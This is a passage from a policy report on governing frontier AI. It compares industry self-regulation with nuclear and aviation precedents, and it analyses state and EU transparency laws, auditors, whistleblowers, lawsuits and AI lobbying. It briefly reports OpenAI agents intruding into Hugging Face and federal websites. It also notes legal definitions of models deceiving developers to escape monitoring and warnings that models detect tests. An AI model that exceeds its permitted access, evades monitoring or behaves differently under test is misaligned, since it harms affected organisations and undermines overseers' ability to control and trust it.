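During development, Boeing had increased how far the software could move the tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials did not know. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's final report in September 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator. At least four of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 percent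 of respondents in the certification unit perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging.

An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound and had helped make flying very safe. That December, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the members of Boeing's unit and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through salary decisions and furlough rankings.

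The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing at least $20 billion. A company's interest in avoiding disaster is evidently not enough to make it careful, at least when a competitor is winning orders with a new model, as Airbus was.

### What separated success from failure

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King looks back on this research and concludes that effective programmes need outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on members. The three cases suggest further conditions.

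| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Boeing's certification unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Expulsion, never used | Lost insurance, federal shutdown | FAA could withdraw its delegation |
| **Outside inspection** | Not required | Other utilities' staff and federal inspectors | Mostly Boeing employees |
| **Shared fate** | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and insurance | Weak, since Airbus could gain |
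| **Membership** | 130 to 160 firms of about 1,500 | Every operator | One company |
| **Threat of law** | Real, and new laws followed | Constant | A regulator that relied on Boeing for information |

Frontier AI does worst on sanctions. The White House accord contains no penalties, and no insurer or licensing agency can stop a developer that ignores it. The EU and California can punish some breaches of their own laws, but that is government regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest, though it accepts that accredited laboratories or auditors could improve it.

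Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests copying the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. Governments would require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that the developers own and that could refuse to cover a careless member. Trout works for a company that insures AI. Sceptics can reply that Three Mile Island's operator was insured when the accident happened, but its cover came from an ordinary insurer, and Trout argues that a mutual handles such shared risks better.

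Outside inspection of AI companies is only partly in place. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies admit evaluators at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet delivered all the access they promised, and the accord's deadline for hiring auditors has not passed. Responsible Care's certification record suggests asking these auditors to test whether dangerous behaviour has become rarer, since checking only that the right procedures exist may change nothing. Boeing's experience suggests asking who sets the inspectors' pay. INPO shows that industry-funded inspection can work if the inspectors are experts and somebody else can act on what they find.

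AI companies share a reputation. After an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in July, people demanded a slowdown across the whole industry. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to hurt every developer. But nuclear operators were also liable for part of one another's losses, as aashishreddy explains in a newsletter, and AI companies are not. Most utilities also did not compete for the same customers, while an AI company might gain users from a rival's accident. King and Lenox add that companies worried about a shared reputation can try to change public perceptions instead of reducing the danger.

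Frontier AI has few enough companies for self-regulation. Six signed the accord, far fewer than the 26 utilities in INPO. But INPO included every American operator, while no AI body includes the Chinese developers or all the smaller Western ones. Some smaller developers distrust self-regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

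The threat of law has grown but remains uncertain. *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (Le360, 2026) reports that in September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are more likely to pass a law, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The threat of law is also not always enough to make self-regulation work. In the case of Responsible Care, the laws were passed, but members still did no better than other firms at cutting pollution.

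One proposal would supply several of the missing conditions. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also slow the industry if necessary. FINRA's powers rest on federal law, and the agency that oversees it must approve its rules. A body that the AI companies set up alone would lack both that legal basis and that oversight.

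### Limits of the comparison

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the successful one had nearly all of them and no comparison group. Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models. In 2011 American utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 fixed sites, using a few known designs, and inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation exposure. AI developers release new models every few months, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science for assessing them. A model that passes one test may also change before the next test.

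The oil spill commission faced a similar problem when it considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling, where companies use varied technology and guard it from competitors. It still recommended a safety institute, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. Industry officials told the commission that the lobbying group's safety standards had sunk to a level almost every company could already meet.

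Stopping a dangerous operation is also harder in AI. The NRC could close Peach Bottom, but once a developer has published a model's weights, neither its competitors nor a regulator can take them back.

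## What do transparency laws require, and who can enforce them?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force so far. The state laws leave each company to write its own safety rules, then penalise it for hiding or breaking them, which makes some formerly voluntary promises legally enforceable.

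### How disclosure is supposed to work

Transparency laws require a company to publish what it will do, so that outsiders can compare its conduct with its promises and someone with legal power can act on any breach. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. When the developer releases a model, it must report how far outside evaluators took part. If the report mentions none, a journalist can spot the discrepancy and the state's attorney general can sue. But if the framework promises only to "consider" outside tests, skipping them doesn't break the promise. If the report is false and no employee speaks up, nobody may learn the truth. Even a clear breach goes unpunished if the attorney general has no time for the case.

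*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, defends this approach. It argues that officials who write detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure provides evidence for better rules, and in the meantime the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions. Contributors to the guide have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, which is relevant when weighing its advice to trust companies first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

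The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law includes no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

### California

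California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text enacted in 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

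- publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally;
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part;
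- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

Catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes bias, job losses and most harms to individual users.

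A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

California had considered much tougher rules. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power, or 30 percent for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Late amendments also weakened SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists changes that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The list does not show who asked for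 these changes or whether they served the public.

By the start of October 2026, Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's SB 53. But it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

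The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and large developers will share the office's costs. They must file a statement naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and each day without one can cost them $1,000. The office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, so the state can tighten some duties without passing another law.

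Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The registration and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

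| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties begin** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits in 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Computing threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Outside checks** | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
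| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow a similar approach. A federal law could still override all the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

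### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator many more requirements to enforce. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

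The code of practice, which critics say was weakened during drafting, turns these duties into more specific steps. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, followed by a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

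The public sees less under the code than under SB 53. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. In California, officials often have to rely on the same published documents as everyone else until they open an investigation. Britain has no comparable law.

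### What does breaking a promise cost?

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a framework that requires two weeks of safety tests before release. Skipping the tests would let it sell a new model 14 days earlier and earn an extra $2 million in profit a day, for a gain of $28 million. If there is a one-in-four chance that an enforcer finds out and wins the case, the expected penalty is a quarter of the fine.

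| Fine | Expected penalty | Chance of being caught that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | $0.25 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, repeat violation) | $0.75 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| $600 million (EU maximum) | $150 million | About 5 percent |
| $60 million (a tenth of the EU maximum) | $15 million | About 47 percent |

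The fine matters little in the American cases. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Even if a court counted each of the 14 days as a separate violation, the expected penalty would be only $3.5 million, an eighth of the gain. The EU's maximum fine would deter this company, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine a tenth as large would not deter it if the chance of being caught were the same.

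The example leaves out consequences that may matter more to a company than the fine. A lawsuit by an attorney general would give journalists and business customers an official account of the broken promise, and injured people could cite it in their own claims. Investors might also sue a listed company. These consequences depend on someone discovering and proving the breach, so the framework's content matters as much as the size of the fine.

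### Vague promises and hidden evidence

SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable without setting a standard for how good they must be. A company that promises ten safety tests for every model and runs nine has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and runs two probably hasn't. This gives the first company a reason to promise less next year.

The frameworks already give companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or could veto them. The median company scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk, and most scored near zero on procedures for finding dangers not yet listed. An attorney general can't show that the wrong person approved a release if the framework names nobody. Stelling and colleagues also note that the law is unclear about what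 counts as breaching a framework.

SB 53 lets a company rewrite its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law was in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Anthropic published both. This is better than a silent edit because it gives critics something to argue with, but a company can make the change even if nobody accepts its reasons.

Companies may not compete to promise less, because customers, recruits and the organisations that rank frameworks notice weak ones. A company that wants a reputation for safety needs an impressive framework. New York's requirement for detail should also help, and its new office could make the rules more specific. The EU code addresses weak frameworks more directly by setting minimum criteria for their contents.

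Redactions make it harder to check whether developers do what they say. All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer initially decides what to redact, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general who opens a case can therefore seek the redacted text, but a researcher whose work might have prompted the case can't see it.

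Public-records laws do not give outsiders access to incident reports or summaries of internal risks. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year starting in January 2027. With so few developers covered, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but there is less reason to hide that a company skipped a test.

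### Who chooses the auditor?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer operating in the state to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2028, to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor could see information that the public can't. The developer chooses the auditor and pays its fees, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

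The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must explain any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy, so officials may not see the passages they need to decide whether to investigate.

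Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings may want to be hired again next year. Financial auditing shows how much this can matter. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

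Illinois has copied only part of this system. Its law doesn't expressly ban an auditor from selling the developer other services, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest. It doesn't require that independent directors choose the auditor or that the developer change auditors after a set number of years, and it assigns nobody to inspect the auditors' work.

Better evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks put the figure at 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.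 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Chimney readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model.

The supply of qualified auditors is another problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single federal rulebook, argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The group's members benefit from delay, but the objection is reasonable because the Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", and frontier AI safety has no standards as settled as those in accounting. The Illinois House still passed the bill 110 to 0, and the wait until 2028 gives audit firms time to hire and train.

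Even a competent and honest audit may reveal little about danger, because a developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework, much as chemical companies could pass certification without cutting their emissions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. An auditor who confirms that a company ran every test it promised would miss them too.

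### Incidents and investigations

Developers must report incidents so that officials learn of dangers in time to act. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. All three require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, the deadline ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

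The state definitions would miss many warnings. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no injury or other harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

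The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how narrow this reporting requirement is. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*), but developers may not have had to report it, because nobody was hurt and it did no serious damage. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

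California Attorney General Rob Bonta nonetheless opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. His announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), refers to compliance with California laws without naming SB 53. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with the websites of two federal agencies. The company told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings, and that it looked forward to giving Bonta information.

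Bonta called oversight of OpenAI and Anthropic a "top priority" in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December. The law is less than a year old and investigations take time, so the lack of reported penalties is weak evidence about whether the state will enforce it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know that a published report is false. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because a dangerous decision may be legal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

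An employee who sues for retaliation needs to show only that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees and can block a dismissal while the case continues.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who came across a falsified test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers but not statements to the press, so it would not cover public warnings like Jacob Coxon's.

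Illinois protects the same group of employees but omits California's special rule on proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section, while Connecticut passed a narrower law that focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The EU's general whistleblower directive is broader, covering contractors and former workers as well as current employees, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act.

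Anthropic's stock market listing gives whistleblowers a financial incentive that the state AI laws lack. Someone who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company misled investors can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who exposes a false safety claim could qualify, provided the claim mattered to investors.

### When a public promise becomes a legal duty

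Enforcers can sometimes use consumer protection law to punish a company for breaking a promise that no AI law covers. Federal and state laws in the United States ban deceptive business practices. These laws don't require a company to publish a safety policy, but if it makes a specific false claim that matters to its customers, an enforcer can treat the claim as deception.

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the website host GeoCities of misleading users about what it did with their personal information, although no general federal law required the company to have a privacy policy. The FTC could similarly challenge an AI developer that falsely claimed "outside experts test every model before release". It could not do the same with "We take safety seriously", because a court would probably regard that as a vague boast.

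The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019. States can seek penalties sooner. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. A false safety claim repeated to thousands of customers might therefore cost an AI company far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty, though the state would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead them.

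Florida's case against OpenAI is the closest to this model. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued under the state's deceptive and unfair practices act on 1 June 2026. The office alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices while disregarding safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models*. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, including teenagers. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports.

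Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI went further in a suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from each developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They mainly argue that the companies' practices are unfair, rather than that the companies broke promises. According to Athrappully, they argue that the companies violate the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from intrusion.

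California's unfair competition law could give private groups a way around SB 53, which reserves its penalties for the attorney general. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under the unfair competition law, but they can ask for a court order, which might matter much more to a developer than a $1 million fine. They must first show that they lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits argue they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna.

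The companies' own statements are the suit's best evidence. The complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors, filed two days earlier, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also invokes a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

The request for a freeze will probably be harder to win than an argument about past harm. The companies can reply that California's legislature considered the danger and chose disclosure over a ban. A judge may also be reluctant to decide how fast an industry should develop or whether one model is more capable than another. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside checks on systems that can hack, would avoid some of these problems.

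Using a developer's candid public estimates of catastrophic risk as evidence in lawsuits also gives it a reason to publish fewer of them. SB 53 bans misleading statements about that risk, which limits how reassuring the company can be, but it can still say less outside the documents the law requires.

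## Do anti-corruption rules reach the AI industry's political money?

The developers covered by these disclosure laws, and their investors, also spend money to influence who writes the next laws and what goes into them. Most of this spending is legal, because American anti-corruption law mainly punishes a provable trade of money for an official act, and hiring lobbyists or buying election advertising doesn't require such a trade.

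### Lobbying budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the companies' figures. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms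 report, which a company's own figure should already include.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But the newer companies' budgets are growing quickly. Nvidia spent $640,000 in all of 2024 and $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's filings show that it lobbied on chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their electricity, while OpenAI's topics included safety oversight, copyright and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

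### Two super PAC networks

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). It funds two super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

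Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. It also has a committee for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that can keep its donors secret. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in total and announced its gifts. Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

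*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections. The condition may achieve less than it appears to, because a group that planned to spend $20 million of its other donors' money on policy education could use a restricted gift for that and spend the $20 million on campaigns instead. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, also notes that critics have suggested Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its business.

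Published fundraising totals for Leading the Future differ because some count more than its main committee, and voters can check only the committee's total, which appears in a federal filing. That filing showed $50.3 million, while the network announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

### What the money did in 2026

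Spending totals differ for similar reasons:

- Gage gives $72.3 million up to 6 November. This counts federal independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. Industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of it and groups that want tougher rules spent $44.4 million, including some unconnected to Public First.
- NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. The second number is Public First's own.
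- Sledge counts $50.7 million that the two networks spent in the primaries alone.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives more than $180 million, which is what AI companies, executives and investors donated to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

Public First's own total is at least $18.6 million higher than its share of Gage's total. The difference probably includes spending on issue advertising, staff and state races. A federal count leaves out state races such as the campaign for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million.

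Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, 42 percent of their total primary spending. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections, though the attacks may still have hurt him.

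Leading the Future may have wanted the race to frighten other legislators, and such a threat can work without further spending. But after the primary, OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Both networks then largely avoided close contests. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, although a late $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, may have raised that share.

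In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, or 85 percent, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Ten of Public First's 17 won, or 59 percent. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective, because win rates depend on which seats a group chooses. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. It should expect about 43 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future did slightly worse than that. According to Gage, it entered three competitive general-election races, including Graham's, and lost them all.

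Public First's results mostly followed party lines in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Among the candidates it backed, Gage lists five winners, four of them Democrats, and four losers, all Republicans. Two other groups campaigned against 11 candidates friendly to the AI industry. All 11 lost, but most were Republicans. AI seems not to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, as Hashim argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

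Money spent on a safe seat may still buy a donor gratitude or a meeting, but it doesn't guarantee the politician's support. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, yet he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that only wants to stop a bill therefore needs far fewer senators on its side than one that wants to pass it.

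### Bribery needs a deal

Under federal law, a bribe does not have to go to the official personally. The difficulty is proving the connection between the gift and an official act.

In 2016 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman. The Court held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an official act. An earlier decision requires prosecutors who charge an official with extortion over a campaign contribution to prove that the official made an explicit promise in return. A developer that donates and then gets a friendly hearing therefore does not break the law by that alone.

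Political money can still be a bribe when there is proof of a deal. The electricity company FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million, mostly into a nonprofit that Larry Householder, the speaker of Ohio's House, secretly controlled. He pushed through a bailout worth more than $1 billion for two nuclear plants, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy. Prosecutors had recordings, messages and insiders willing to testify. Both AI networks include the same kind of nonprofit, but nobody has published comparable evidence about them.

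Gifts to President Trump from AI executives and their companies have raised suspicions that go well beyond what has been proved. Sam Altman gave $1 million to the inaugural fund. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a company he co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter campaign finance rules. The day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a privately funded data centre project. Meta also gave the inauguration $1 million, and Mark Zuckerberg later gained a seat on the president's science council, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

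There is documentary evidence of the gifts and the later events, but not of an exchange between them. Campaign Legal Center calls the inaugural fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery", but that judgement does not prove any particular bribe. Companies may legally give unlimited amounts to an inaugural committee, which only has to report its donors.

### Lobbying disclosure in the United States and Europe

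The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Companies don't have to name the officials or disclose what they asked for. OpenAI reported in its filing that it discussed antitrust protection, for example, but not which protection it wanted.

A person generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their time for a client over three months. A chief executive who has one dinner with the president can easily fall below that threshold, although the dinner may matter more than 100 meetings between lobbyists and congressional staff. The law also doesn't limit how much a company can spend on lobbying.

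The European Union makes lobbying contacts easier to trace. European commissioners, their advisers and the Commission's managers may meet lobbyists only if those lobbyists are on the EU's Transparency Register, and must publish the meetings. Members of the European Parliament must publish theirs too. Registered companies estimate their annual lobbying costs and list the laws they are trying to influence. These records let researchers calculate industry's share of senior officials' meetings on AI, which nobody can do for Congress.

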